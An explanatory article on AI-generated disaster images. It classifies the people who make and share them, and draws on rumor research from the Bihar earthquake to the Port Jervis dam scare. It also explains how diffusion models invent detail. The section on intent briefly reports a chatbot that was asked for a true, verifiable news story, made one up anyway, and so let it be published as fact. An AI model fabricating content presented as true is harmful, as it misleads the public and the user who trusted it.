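# Well-meaning spread of AI-generated images and video when crisis information is scarce

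## Who makes and shares synthetic crisis images, and with what intent

Synthetic crisis images are pictures and videos, made or altered with generative AI, that show earthquakes, floods, attacks and other emergencies. Fact-checkers found them after the Tibet earthquake and the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, and after the Afghan earthquake later that year. When floods struck the border of Nepal and Tibet in August 2026, AI pictures circulated alongside old clips of floods in other countries, as Nicholas (2026) reported in *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*.

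Some people who make synthetic crisis images are swindlers or propagandists. Others want to mourn, honour rescuers or show what a place must look like before any photographer arrives, and many who share the images believe they are real photographs. Whether a label, a blocked image request or a delay before sharing helps depends heavily on which of these people it affects.

### The basic terms

An invented flood will serve for the definitions. A river bursts its banks at night and cuts a town in two.

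| Term | Meaning | In the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Images, video or audio that a generative AI model has made or materially altered | A resident has an image generator draw the market square under water |
| Information gap | The period in which the public wants more news of an event than reliable sources supply | Until dawn the council offers one line of advice, while thousands want to know if the bridge still stands |
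| Rumor | An unverified account that people pass on while trying to understand an uncertain situation; it may prove true or false | Neighbours tell one another that the bridge has gone |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person spreading it | An aunt forwards the picture of the square as a photograph from that night |
| Disinformation | False or misleading content that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive | A man who wants the mayor out posts the same picture with an invented count of the dead |

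Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) uses a wider definition of synthetic media. It covers content that is "commonly" generated or modified with AI, so it can include content made with older editing tools. Definitions differ more over intent. Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan's 2017 study for the Council of Europe, which First Draft's *Council of Europe Report* summarises, uses "misinformation" for false content that people share without meaning harm, and "disinformation" for false content that they knowingly share to cause it. Someone who fakes a picture of a collapsing dam to make the neighbours evacuate means to deceive them but not to harm them, so the picture is disinformation under the definitions in the table but not under a test of harmful intent.

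### Five kinds of actor

An *open-maker* creates a synthetic image as a tribute, an illustration or a reconstruction and does not present it as a photograph. A well-known tribute is a 2023 picture of a Greek rescuer holding a child. Institutions make reconstructions too. After the mudslides of August 2026, Chinese official media used AI-generated material to show how the disaster had probably begun. Human Rights Watch's *Tibet Flood Victims Have a Right to Be Heard* (2026) objects that censors were meanwhile suppressing real footage of people running from the water. Such a reconstruction counts as open-making only if viewers learn that it is a reconstruction.

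A *sincere sharer* passes on a synthetic image believing it shows the real event. Professionals do this too, not just the elderly relatives usually given as examples. Five major British news organisations, including The Times, ran pictures of the Afghan earthquake that were very likely AI-made, according to Full Fact's *'Afghanistan earthquake' images used by major UK media outlets* (2025). DW found a university professor sharing an AI video of a damaged skyscraper in Thailand, apparently without questioning it.

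An *indifferent sharer* knows or suspects that an image is synthetic but shares it for the feeling or point it expresses. This attitude is easy to find in comment threads. *Communicating the Crisis or Misinforming the Public?* (Elhosary, Issaka and colleagues, 2026) found that some commenters on an AI video of firefighters saving animals from the Los Angeles fires defended such images as a way to convey urgency when real footage is lacking.

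Others post synthetic crisis images for *money or attention*. *AI's latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement* (Vargas, 2026) describes AI-made and recycled disaster clips from Venezuela and China being used to attract views. These posters want an audience, and a real image would serve them just as well if one were available.

A *deliberate deceiver* makes or spreads a synthetic image to convince others that it is real. The motive is often political. The fact-checking organisation Cazadores de Fake News reported in *Denying is not fact-checking* (2026) that some users fabricated content after the double earthquake in Venezuela in June 2026 because they believed a viral post could weaken a government they rejected. It thought that most of the rumors and false posts came spontaneously from ordinary citizens.

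The categories overlap. An account that collects donations with a fake picture of an injured child is both seeking money and deceiving people. The distinction is still useful because cutting off advertising income may discourage someone who posts for profit but will have little effect on someone who posts to bring down a minister. First Draft's *One year on, we're still not recognizing the complexity of information disorder* argues more generally that financial, political, social and psychological motives call for different remedies.

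### One picture in many hands

The history of one AI video shows why these labels fit acts better than they fit images. On 18 November 2024, a Chinese account that posts AI-generated videos published a clip of a small child in a woollen hat, caked in dust and pinned under rubble. Abrar, in *Old and AI-generated images circulated following Tibet earthquake*, traced the clip to that account, which had other AI videos of the same child. According to Zhang, in *AI generated fake news is taking over my family*, the creator said at the time that the clip was AI-generated and later told an interviewer that it was about what war does to civilians. When first posted, the video was therefore the work of an open-maker.

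On 7 January 2025, a magnitude 6.8 earthquake struck Dingri County in Tibet. People reposted an AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble, adding prayers for the region, and viewers took the child for a real victim. Asia Business Daily's *Child Trapped Under Building Debris 'So Pitiful'* quotes comments from people who wept over the picture and asked whether the child was safe. OECD's *AI-generated images fuel earthquake misinformation* (2025) reports that other accounts used the "buried boy" to ask for donations. Police in Qinghai province detained one user for falsely linking the pictures to the earthquake, according to Newsgd's *Chinese netizen detained for fabricating link*.

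Indifferent sharers are the hardest to document. Abrar found a Facebook post that set the picture of the child, who has six fingers on one hand, beside three praying-hands symbols. Nothing in the post shows whether its author noticed the extra finger and shared the picture anyway out of sympathy, which would make the share indifferent, or missed it and shared sincerely. The same uncertainty applies to the user in Qinghai, whom police treated as a deceiver. The identical post would have been an honest mistake if that user had believed the caption.

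The people who make and share an image can have different intents. Wardle and Derakhshan account for this by separating the creation of a message from its production as a media item and from its distribution, and a Council of Europe leaflet on their work includes questions about people's motivation at each stage. Deceivers can exploit this separation. Starbird's research on disinformation, as summarised by the podcast News Over Noise, describes collaborations between knowing agents and unwitting crowds.

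The maker's intent can also be unclear when a post discloses that AI was used. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case in which Chinese authorities detained the publisher of a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, although the post carried an AI label. The label was accurate, but the claim that a bridge had fallen was still false. The false claim is some evidence of an intent to deceive, while the label is evidence against it, since people who set out to fool others seldom label their work.

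### What a post reveals about intent

An outsider can tell very little about intent from the picture alone. In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose the most plausible purpose of an AI edit from seven options, including misinformation, privacy and humor. The model agreed with the reference answer 64.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for always choosing the most common purpose. On kinds of edit absent from its training, it did no better than always choosing the most common purpose. The reference answers came from two other AI models, and Nguyen and colleagues state that they label plausible uses of an edit, not its author's motive.

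Captions help models classify the intent behind an image. Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?*, gathered 9,576 posts with AI images from X and Reddit and had models sort them into those three classes using picture and text together. The best model matched the assigned labels 71.6% of the time, where random guessing would match a third. The art and humor labels came largely from the forum in which a post appeared. The misinformation label came from Community Notes, the corrections that X users write on one another's posts. Contributors who tick "factual error" or "missing context" are judging a post's content rather than the poster's intent, so an honest mistake and a deliberate lie would get the same label.

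Elhosary and colleagues had a similar difficulty with 83 posts about the Los Angeles fires. They read each caption and coded 42.1% of the visuals as illustrating the disaster and 36.1% as intended to misinform. Under their codebook, a post belongs in the illustrating group only if it clearly states that the work is AI-generated, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that few of the visuals carried appropriate labels. One researcher coded the whole sample and a second checked eight posts, with good agreement, but that agreement cannot show what the caption writers believed. The percentages are best taken as a rough sign that both purposes were common among visuals that fact-checkers had flagged.

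What people do after posting is somewhat better evidence of their intent. In February 2026, a bridge under construction in Jiangsu province collapsed and killed five people, and a local television station in Inner Mongolia broadcast parts of a viral clip that appeared to show the collapse. According to Annie Lab's *False* (2026), the clip was probably AI-generated from a photograph of the building work, and the station deleted its post. The British newsrooms also removed their Afghan pictures after Full Fact contacted them. Sincere sharers behave this way, but a deceiver who feared the police would also delete a post. Leaving a post up does not prove bad faith either, since the person who posted it may never have seen the correction. A prompt public admission of the error is probably the most telling sign of sincerity, because a deceiver has little to gain from it.

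Journalists tend to supply a motive when evidence is missing. In December 2025, a picture of a wrecked railway bridge in Lancaster, England, spread after a small earthquake, and the rail operator stopped trains to inspect the bridge, which was intact. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) blamed a "prankster". Nearly two weeks later, *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), by the law firm CMS, still described the image's precise origin as unverified. Its maker may have been joking, trying out a tool or hoping to frighten people.

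Technical traces do not reveal why someone made an image. When before-and-after pictures of a flooded Nepalese town appeared in August 2026, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found a hidden watermark in both with OpenAI's verification tool. This established that someone had made them with OpenAI's software, but not why.

A user's instructions to the AI tool would be much better evidence of intent, but outsiders almost never see them. China Daily reported a 2026 case, involving a text story, in which Chinese police did. A woman who posted for traffic and profit had asked a chatbot for a recent news story about an act of bravery, requiring that it be true and verifiable and have a sensational headline. The chatbot made up a story, and she published it. Her posts had earned her 15 yuan, about two dollars, in nearly a year. The public evidence pointed to her having fabricated the story, but her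 prompt suggests that she wanted money and may well have believed what she posted.

Researchers usually have only public posts, often ones that fact-checkers picked because they had already gone viral. Their datasets record what a post contained and how others judged it, but not what the poster believed at the time, and readers can seldom work that out later.

### The case for "rumor"

In *Rumors Have Rules*, Emma Spiro and Kate Starbird (2023) propose a way to act without that knowledge. Their team at the University of Washington had studied rumors in disasters for years, but after 2016 it adopted the language of misinformation. During the 2020 US election, the team worked with dozens of students who searched social media for unsubstantiated claims about voting. They found the terms "misinformation" and "disinformation" cumbersome, confusing and sometimes inaccurate, and in 2022 the team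 went back to "rumor".

Spiro and Starbird argue that responders must know a claim is false before calling it misinformation, and must also know that somebody meant to deceive before calling it disinformation. Early in a crisis they know neither, and a wrong verdict damages their credibility. Officials can call the claim a "rumor" without making either judgment, and begin at once with questions they can answer: how uncertain people are, how much the matter means to them, and how likely the story is to spread. Spiro and Starbird add that the word encourages empathy, because it treats people who pass on a story as trying to make sense of events. Rumors can also be true, particularly when a company or an agency has reasons to hide the truth.

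They concede that responders must weigh potential harm as well as potential spread, and that "disinformation" remains the better word for clearly manipulative campaigns. Their evidence is thin so far, consisting of their own working experience and feedback from a few election officials. It includes no trial of whether responders do better when they think in terms of rumor.

Their essay does not discuss how a fake image can accompany a true claim. In Jiangsu, a bridge did fall, but the video of it was fake. A responder who knows that a clip is synthetic still has to find out whether the event happened, so one post may need two labels, "rumor" for the claim and "synthetic" for the picture. The word "rumor" is also not neutral everywhere. Chinese law provides for the detention of people who intentionally disturb public order by "spreading rumors", and Human Rights Watch counted at least ten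 people punished for "rumormongering" over the 2026 mudslides.

### Four questions for any countermeasure

If responders cannot tell people's intent in advance, they have to ask how a measure would affect each kind of actor who might be responsible for a post. Four questions cover most of what they need to consider.

1. *Does it reach this actor?* The creator of the buried boy disclosed that the video was AI-generated. Many of those who met it in January, under a caption about Tibet, plainly never saw the disclosure.
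2. *Will the actor cooperate with it?* The British newsrooms took their pictures down when a fact-checker contacted them. Someone who wants the picture believed will look for a way round.
3. *Does it meet or leave unmet the wish for information?* People asked whether the child was safe. Learning that the child never existed answers them, but they still know nothing about the families who really were under the rubble in Dingri.
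4. *What does it cost true or useful content?* Posts from the scene help rescuers to find stranded people and map damage, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* (2025) points out. After the Dingri earthquake Chinese authorities summoned 21 Tibetans who had shared information about it, accused them of spreading "false information" and removed photographs and videos, according to Nyidon, in *21 Tibetan netizens interrogated and punished for sharing updates on Dingri earthquake*.

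## Why people fill an information gap

The people who asked online whether the buried child in Tibet was safe were looking for news. Psychologists and sociologists studied this kind of search for news long before image generators existed. They called the result rumor, and several of their best cases come from disasters.

### An earthquake in Bihar

On 15 January 1934, an earthquake of magnitude 8 or slightly more struck northern India and Nepal. Counts of the dead in India range from about 7,000 to 20,000, and about 8,500 people died in Nepal. The region had gone a century without a major earthquake. Jamuna Prasad, a social psychologist, interviewed people and collected observations and newspaper accounts to learn why rumors spread afterwards. According to Marcussen's *Acts of Aid*, a history of the relief effort, this was apparently the first academic research on the earthquake.

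The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani summarises Prasad's answer in an encyclopedia article, *Rumor*. When people cannot account for a change in their surroundings, they have a distracting sense of incompleteness and try to understand the new situation by "completing the incomplete". Someone who has felt an earthquake but heard nothing from the next town knows only part of what happened and welcomes a neighbour's guess about the rest.

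People wanted to know why the earthquake happened as well as what it had damaged. Gandhi called it a divine punishment for the sin of untouchability, and the poet Rabindranath Tagore publicly rejected that idea as unscientific. Neither man was spreading a rumor, but an information gap can include questions like theirs, which photographs and casualty counts can't answer.

Prasad thought people filled information gaps as a group, a view that most of the psychologists who followed him did not share. In *When social psychology became less social* (2002), Prashant Bordia and Nicholas DiFonzo argue that he had correctly identified the basic variables behind rumor, but that mainstream researchers in the 1940s ignored them and studied individuals instead.

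Prasad's study became famous because the American psychologist Leon Festinger used it as a key example for his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find inconsistency uncomfortable and try to reduce it. Festinger believed that the rumors came from people who had felt the shock but suffered no damage. In his view, they were frightened but could see no danger, so they accepted alarming stories that justified their fear. Marcussen objects that Prasad began collecting rumors in Patna, where people had good reason to be afraid because many houses lay in ruins and the surrounding district recorded almost 150 deaths. The Bihar rumors are therefore weak support for Festinger's theory, but the objection does not undermine Prasad's simpler account, in which people try to explain a change they do not understand.

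### Importance times ambiguity

The best-known theory of rumor came out of the Second World War. Gordon Allport and Leo Postman set it out in a 1945 paper, *The Basic Psychology of Rumor*, which Schramm (1960) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. They argued that rumors on a subject circulate in proportion to its importance and its ambiguity in the lives of the people concerned. In a book two years later they wrote this as a formula:

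R ~ i × a

Here *R* is the amount of rumor in circulation, *i* is the subject's importance to the people concerned, *a* is the ambiguity of the evidence about it, and ~ means "varies with". Because the formula multiplies the two factors, there is no rumor if either is zero. People do not spread rumors about something that means nothing to them, however unclear it is, or about something that everyone already knows for certain.

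The invented flood from the previous section can show how the formula works. Thousands of people want to know whether the bridge still stands. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 10, are also invented.

| Situation | Importance (*i*) | Ambiguity (*a*) | *i × a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable news of the bridge | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| An engineer whom people trust reports on its condition | 8 | 2 | 16 |
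| A platform removes one false post about it, and no report arrives | 8 | 8 | 64 |

The engineer's report cuts the product to a quarter of what it was. Removing the false post changes neither factor, because the bridge matters as much as before and people still know nothing about it. They will keep asking, and someone will offer another answer. A correction can do more than a removal if it adds information about the bridge. For example, "that picture is fake, and the bridge was open at four o'clock" partly answers people's question, which "that picture is fake" does not.

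Shibutani points out that nobody has demonstrated the exact form of the formula. Importance and ambiguity have no agreed units, and Allport and Postman could just as well have added the two factors as multiplied them. If they had added them, the engineer's report would lower the total from 16 to 10, a fall of three-eighths instead of three-quarters, and a subject that nobody cared about could still produce rumors. It is safest to read the formula as claiming only that more importance or more ambiguity should mean more rumor.

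Silence is only one cause of ambiguity. Allport and Postman also describe people who receive conflicting reports, none more credible than another, and people who have an official account but distrust it. They found some evidence of distrust on 20 February 1942, when 68% of about 200 college students they questioned thought American losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the government had admitted. Three days later President Roosevelt, the most authoritative source available, denied the rumors in a radio speech. When the researchers questioned a similar group on 25 February, about two-thirds of those who had missed the speech still believed the losses were greater, and so did roughly 44% even of those who had heard or read it. Students who followed the president's speeches may already have trusted him more, so the speech may have changed fewer minds than the difference suggests. In the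 worked example, the engineer's report reduces ambiguity to 2 only because people trust the engineer.

In 1953 Chorus proposed adding a third factor to the formula, people's critical sense, usually written as *c* and placed below the line: R ~ i × a / c. If the townspeople's critical sense rises from 1 to 2, the 64 in the first row of the table becomes 32. *How Idle is Idle Talk* (Donovan, 2007), a history of rumor research, reports that Chorus did not expect critical listeners necessarily to stop a rumor. Chorus thought they were more likely to make it accurate, because they checked it as they passed it on. The formula does not measure that improvement, because it gives only the amount of rumor.

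Ralph Rosnow's 1991 review of the research identified four conditions for the spread of rumors: personal anxiety, general uncertainty, credulity and outcome-relevant involvement. Uncertainty here means roughly the same as ambiguity. Credulity is the hearer's trust in the rumor, and involvement is how much the outcome affects the hearer. An older study by Festinger and colleagues, described by Shibutani, suggests how much involvement can matter. A rumor went round a housing project that a community worker who was trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. Among residents with children aged one to five, 62% had heard it, compared with 28% of other residents.

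The evidence on anxiety is less consistent. Anthony (1973), in *Anxiety and Rumor*, chose four groups of eight people for their high or low scores on an anxiety questionnaire, then started a rumor in each group through one well-connected member. The anxious groups passed the rumor on more often, although all four rated their topics as about equally important. The sample was small, and the questionnaire measured people's general anxiety rather than how much the rumor frightened them. Pezzo and Beckstead (2006), in *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*, studied rumors after a student's sudden death from meningitis and after the sniper shootings around Washington, DC. They found that belief in a rumor strongly predicted whether people passed it on, while the anxiety it caused typically had no overall effect. Belief mattered most for the rumors that caused the most anxiety. That result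 fits people who forward an alarming picture because it seems true better than it fits people who forward anything frightening.

### Rumor as improvised news

Allport and Postman traced rumor to the individual mind. They thought that a rumor both explains and relieves emotional tension. For example, a person who says that the fleet has been wiped out has found a reason for feeling afraid and someone to share the fear with. Shibutani, who called rumor "improvised news", traced it to groups trying to solve a problem. He had studied rumors among Japanese Americans in wartime internment camps, who had urgent questions and few sources they could trust, and he compared those rumors with many other cases.

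Shibutani argues that people in any uncertain situation demand news, which an authoritative source normally supplies. When demand exceeds that supply, people have to rely on one another. They pool what they have seen, propose explanations, reject those that don't fit, and settle on whichever seems most plausible. Censorship and broken telephone lines have the same effect because both restrict supply while people still want to know. Demand falls once the matter is decided, because the information can no longer affect anyone's choices.

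Both theories predict more rumor when an important event is unclear, so counting rumors cannot show which is right. They differ over what a rumor is. Allport and Postman treat it as a message that starts in some original form and can only be damaged by retelling. Shibutani argues that the people concerned put the account together as they talk, so there may be no original message, and the account can get better or worse.

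A plausible account can still be badly wrong. German soldiers who invaded Belgium in 1914 had expected no resistance, and the Belgian army's guerrilla tactics shocked them. They concluded that Catholic priests were inciting civilians to murder and that machine guns stood in church towers. According to Langenhove, whose 1916 study Shibutani cites, the soldiers interpreted what they saw using German ideas about the French irregular fighters in the war of 1870. Survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima guessed somewhat better. DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, mention one theory that the Allies had destroyed the city with a fine mist of petrol and another, correct, that the bomb had released energy by splitting small particles.

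DiFonzo and Bordia add that people use rumors to manage a threat. Someone who hears that a dam is about to burst can leave, and someone who has already lost a house may find the loss easier to bear after talking about how it happened. People can keep talking about a loss when there is nothing left to decide, which Shibutani's account of falling demand does not predict.

Shibutani found that rumors develop differently according to how excited people are.

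| Situation | How people talk | What happens to the content |
|---|---|---|
| Mild excitement, such as a small break in routine | Through friends and colleagues they already know, with reports judged critically | The accepted account is plausible and reasonably accurate |
| Intense excitement, such as a catastrophe | Through new channels that spring up at once, with critical judgment relaxed | The account comes to match the prevailing mood, whether fear, anger or joy |
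| Boredom, with no urgent need for accurate news | For entertainment, often openly calling the story a rumor | The story often expresses attitudes that people otherwise suppress, and those who pass it on may not believe it |

The first hours of a disaster usually fall in the middle row. Sincere sharers should be most common there, because people under strain act on reports they would question on an ordinary day. The bottom row better fits indifferent sharers, who don't need to believe an image to pass it on.

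Donovan's more basic objection is that both theories treat ambiguity as a condition that an event imposes on people, when people sometimes produce it themselves. In 1969 a rumor spread that Paul McCartney of the Beatles had died three years earlier and been replaced by a double. Reliable information was plentiful, but believers treated denials as proof of a cover-up. In internet newsgroups of the 1990s, Donovan watched people defend false stories about child abductions by insisting that nobody could know how many children had disappeared this way. Others said the warning was valuable whether or not the story was true. More facts would have done little for people who did not want to find out. However, her cases are long-lived legends, and few of their tellers faced an urgent decision, whereas the uncertainty in the hours after an earthquake is usually real.

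### Whether rumors get worse as they spread

The theories make different predictions about accuracy. If people are relaying a message from faulty memory, it should become less accurate with every retelling, but if they are solving a problem together, it should sometimes become more accurate.

Allport and Postman tested retelling in the laboratory. They projected a picture full of related details, such as a battle scene or the inside of a subway train. Someone described it, giving about twenty details, to a person who could not see it. That person repeated the description to the next, and so on through six or seven people. The researchers did this with more than forty groups, including students, soldiers, hospital patients and police officials. In the eleven experiments for which they plotted the losses, about 70% of the details were missing after five or six retellings, although hardly any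 time had passed.

Allport and Postman described three changes in the retellings. Reports grew shorter ("leveling"), the details that survived became more prominent ("sharpening"), and the content shifted towards what people expected ("assimilation"). A Red Cross truck that carried explosives in the picture usually carried medical supplies in the retelling. A drugstore in the middle of a block moved to the corner, where Americans expected to find one. Another picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man, and in more than half of the experiments that used it, the razor ended up in the Black man's hand. Allport and Postman thought that even people without personal hostility could make this mistake, because the stereotype was so familiar.

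Allport and Postman listed five ways in which their experiment differed from ordinary life. Subjects spoke before an audience, which made them cautious; without one, they gave about twice as many details. They were also told to be accurate, retold the story almost immediately, and had no personal stake in it. Allport and Postman argued that these four conditions should make laboratory reports more accurate than real rumors. The fifth difference, that subjects could not ask questions, has the opposite effect. In ordinary life a listener can ask "who told you that?" or "which bridge?", and Shibutani saw that exchange as the main part of the process. The lack of a personal stake may also matter more than Allport and Postman allowed, since people tend to remember details when something depends on them.

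In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion* (1955), Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick tested a rumor among people who did have a stake in it. The principal of a girls' school abruptly removed four students from class without explanation, and the researchers planted a rumor linking them to some missing examinations. The events puzzled everyone, but they were important to some girls and relatively unimportant to others. The girls who considered them important passed on the planted rumor far more and came up with far more new rumors of their own. Schachter and Burdick found "absolutely no indication of distortion" in the planted rumor. The experiment supports the importance half of the formula, but it does not show that importance and ambiguity multiply.

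Theodore Caplow studied American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War and, as Shibutani reports, found that many rumors became more accurate as they spread. Soldiers in danger tried to check what they heard, and details dropped out of rumors when officials denied them. Rumors also travelled along a small number of regular paths, which tended to exclude men who had proved unreliable. The soldiers had time to compare a rumor with events and to remember who had been wrong. Someone who sees a stranger's post in the first hour after an earthquake has not had time to compare it with events and does not know whether the stranger has been wrong before.

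*The Effects of a Threatening Rumor on a Disaster-Stricken Community* (Danzig, Thayer and Galanter, 1958) describes a false rumor in Port Jervis, a New York town of about 9,000 people. On 19 August 1955, after Hurricane Diane, the Delaware River rose to nearly 24 feet and flooded much of the town. The following night, a false report spread that the Wallenpaupack Dam, about 45 miles upstream, had broken. Within an hour, about a quarter of the residents had fled.

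The townspeople were ready to believe that the dam had broken. Early on Friday the Associated Press had reported that people near the dam feared a break, then denied the story four hours later. The local newspaper did not print the story, but word got around. Officials checked with the dam on Friday and Saturday, which may explain why the earlier rumors gained little momentum, according to the report's *Historical Background*. On Saturday night an official announced over a fire truck's loudspeaker that the dam had broken, and most people then heard it from relatives, friends or strangers.

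Danzig and colleagues began investigating the next week and interviewed a random sample of 107 residents. Their *Analysis of the Respondent Data* shows that 78 of them had heard the report before any denial, and 26 fled. Of those who heard it, 62% believed it the first time. Before deciding whether to leave, 33 of the 78 (42%) tried to verify it, mostly with officials. (The chapter's summary gives 32%, which does not match its table.) Some turned on the local radio, but the station was not yet back on the air.

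This behaviour only partly fits Shibutani's pattern for intense excitement. Most of those who fled left as soon as they heard the first warning, but a large minority of the people who heard it looked for confirmation in the middle of the night. Fear also varied across the town. Almost 90% of those who fled lived in the area that had flooded the day before, and Danzig and colleagues found that closeness to the river was the only important influence on flight. People who believed the report but were unsure whether the water would reach them were especially likely to seek more information. Danzig and colleagues recommended telling people promptly which areas a disaster threatens.

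People were slower to believe the denials than the alarm. Only 45% of those who had heard the report believed the first source that denied it, and half of those who had fled waited for three or more denials before returning. The researchers thought this was reasonable because someone who ignored a true warning could die, while someone who doubted a true denial would only come home late.

The message hardly changed. The first announcement was that the dam had broken, and people were still saying so when the denials arrived. Danzig and colleagues suggest that there was little room for distortion because residents had been expecting exactly this news. The case is evidence against the idea that rumors always grow less accurate, but it doesn't show that they grow more accurate, since the report was false throughout. A check with people at the dam corrected it.

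Port Jervis and the girls' school also contradict the laboratory findings less than they first appear to. Allport and Postman had found that the losses slowed once a report became short, and that people repeat a short statement faithfully. "The dam has broken" is already short, so it has few details to lose. Caplow's soldiers are harder to reconcile with the findings, because their rumors became more accurate. Allport and Postman's answer was largely a matter of definition. They wrote that when a report turns out to be trustworthy, people have usually had some secure standard to check it against, and it is then doubtful whether the report should be called a rumor. This definition excludes accurate rumors, so the ones that remain will naturally be unreliable.

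The most likely reading of all four studies is that the effect of retelling varies with the circumstances. People lose detail when they have no stake in the message and no chance to ask questions. Those with a stake can keep a short message intact, whether it is true or false, and they improve it when they have the time and means to check it against something outside the conversation.

### From a spoken claim to a picture

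If synthetic images behave like spoken rumors, they should spread most when an event matters a great deal and reliable pictures are scarce, and less once photographers arrive. Removing one image should have little effect on the wish that made people share it. The images should also tend to match what people expect a disaster to look like. In one of Allport and Postman's series, people kept mentioning a church and a cross, both minor details of the picture, because the symbols were familiar. These predictions are extrapolations from studies of talk by Allport and Postman, Shibutani and the others. Later experiments on why people share things online had to test pictures separately.

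AI-generated images differ most from spoken rumors in the evidence they seem to offer. A spoken rumor is only a claim, so someone who hears that a bridge has collapsed can ask how the speaker knows, and speakers often volunteer their doubts. DiFonzo and Bordia note that people often introduce a rumor with words such as "I'm not sure that this is true", and Starbird et al. (2016) found recurring phrases of uncertainty in Twitter posts about crisis rumors. With a picture of a collapsed bridge, any doubt has to go in the caption, and the picture itself looks like the proof a careful listener would have asked for.

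Forwarding an image also differs from retelling a rumor. In the laboratory experiment, the picture stayed on the screen, and the audience could watch the spoken reports drift away from it. A forwarded image keeps most of its detail however many people pass it on, so a false picture does not become vague or absurd as it spreads. The people who share it also cannot easily improve it the way Caplow's soldiers improved their rumors, by dropping the parts that officials denied. They can reject the picture or change the words around it. Those words are still open to leveling, and a note that the image is AI-generated is easily lost, as the story of the buried boy suggests.

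Real, visible evidence can strengthen a rumor without showing that it is true. In 1954 people around Seattle found small pits in their car windscreens, and many blamed fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. They could inspect the damage on their own cars and see photographs of other people's. The pits were real, but they did not show what had caused them. Spiro and Starbird list compelling evidence of this kind as one of the features that help a rumor spread.

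The formula R ~ i × a does not account for such evidence. Suppose a convincing fake picture of the broken bridge reaches the flooded town before the engineer does. People who believe it feel they know what happened, so their sense of ambiguity might fall from 8 to 2, just as it would after a true report. The product would again be 16, but they would now be wrong about the bridge and more likely to share the picture.

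## What people make when no photograph exists, and how it comes to be taken for one

A convincing fake picture of a fallen bridge gives viewers details beyond the claim that the bridge fell, such as which span collapsed, how high the river was and whether a car was on the road at the time. An image model generated these details based on pictures of other places, and no witness reported them.

### Where the detail comes from

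Most current image generators use a method called diffusion. Engineers add random noise to a huge number of captioned pictures, from a light speckle to solid static. The model learns to estimate the noise so that a computer can subtract it. Wu and colleagues trace the modern method to a 2020 paper by Ho and colleagues. Later researchers reduced the computation required by working on a compressed version of the picture, and they linked the method to language models so that people could guide the result with a written request.

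For a single pixel the arithmetic is short. Let *x* be the pixel's true brightness, *ε* the random noise, and *a* a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the original survives. The noisy pixel *y* is then:

y = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

Suppose *x* is 0.8, *ε* is −0.5 and *a* is 0.36. The noisy pixel is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.5), or 0.08. If the model correctly estimates the noise at −0.5, the computer can recover the true brightness as (0.08 + 0.4) / 0.6, or 0.8.

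In training, there is a right answer because a real picture lies under the noise. When a user asks for "a collapsed bridge at night", the computer starts from pure noise, so *a* is 0 and *y* contains nothing of any original picture. The model still estimates the noise and subtracts it, and each of many rounds makes the image look more like the bridges, floodlights and muddy water in its training pictures. The result is a likely picture for those words. Unless the user supplies more, it contains no information about the actual bridge beyond what was in the request.

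A blurred photograph gives the model more information, but not enough to recover the original. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, and many different originals have the same average. Four pixels that all have a brightness of 100 have the same average as four with brightnesses of 40, 160, 40 and 160. The first set might be a plain sleeve and the second a watch strap. If only the average survives, no software can determine which was there, so the model produces whichever looks more like the pictures it was trained on. That guess may be good enough for grass or brickwork, but it is worthless as evidence of what a stranger's face looks like or what small dark object someone is holding.

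Some 2026 models can also search the web or look up images while composing a picture. Wu and colleagues list Google's Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 among the generators with this feature, called search grounding. In the flooded town, such a model could find photographs of the market and put the right church tower behind the wreckage. But if nobody had photographed the fallen bridge, the model's picture of it would still be invented. Wu and colleagues warn that accurate surroundings can make a false claim harder to spot.

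Conversational editing lets a user correct part of a picture by typing an instruction and keep the rest. The picture of the buried child in Tibet showed six fingers on one hand, and a maker who noticed that today could ask for five. Users can also supply reference pictures, up to fourteen for Nano Banana Pro, to keep people and objects the same from one scene to the next. Several views of an imaginary flood would then match, but only because they came from the same references. These are the companies' own descriptions, and Wu and colleagues found no shared tests of how reliably the features work.

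### A tribute to rescuers

On 6 February 2023, earthquakes struck Turkey and Syria, and Greece sent rescuers from EMAK, the disaster unit of its fire service. Two days later Panagiotis Kotridis, a retired general and former commander of the fire service in the Aegean, posted a picture on Facebook of a Greek fireman cradling a small child among the ruins. He wrote that he had made it to honour colleagues who were trying to save people, and added "I am here for you" in Greek, English and Turkish. Greek City Times' *The image of a Greek rescuer holding a Turkish child* reports that he said it was a composition made with Photoshop and the image generator Midjourney, not a real photo.

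Kotridis wanted to thank the Greek crews, not report what had happened. People already knew the crews were at work. Anyone who looked closely could find flaws in the picture, such as the six fingers on the fireman's right hand and the blurred EMAK logo on the sleeve (Loka, 2023). Many people still shared it in praise of the rescuers.

Within days, a swindler was posting Kotridis's picture from a Twitter account opened on 10 February, with an appeal for earthquake victims and the addresses of cryptocurrency wallets that had appeared in scam posts in 2018. The account repeated the appeal eight times in 12 hours, according to the BBC's *Scammers profit from Turkey-Syria earthquake*. Kotridis's picture was free and people already liked it, but the swindler could also have generated a new one. The BBC typed a description of the scene into Midjourney and got extremely similar pictures, according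 to Popular Science's *Charity scammers' latest weapon is AI-generated art*.

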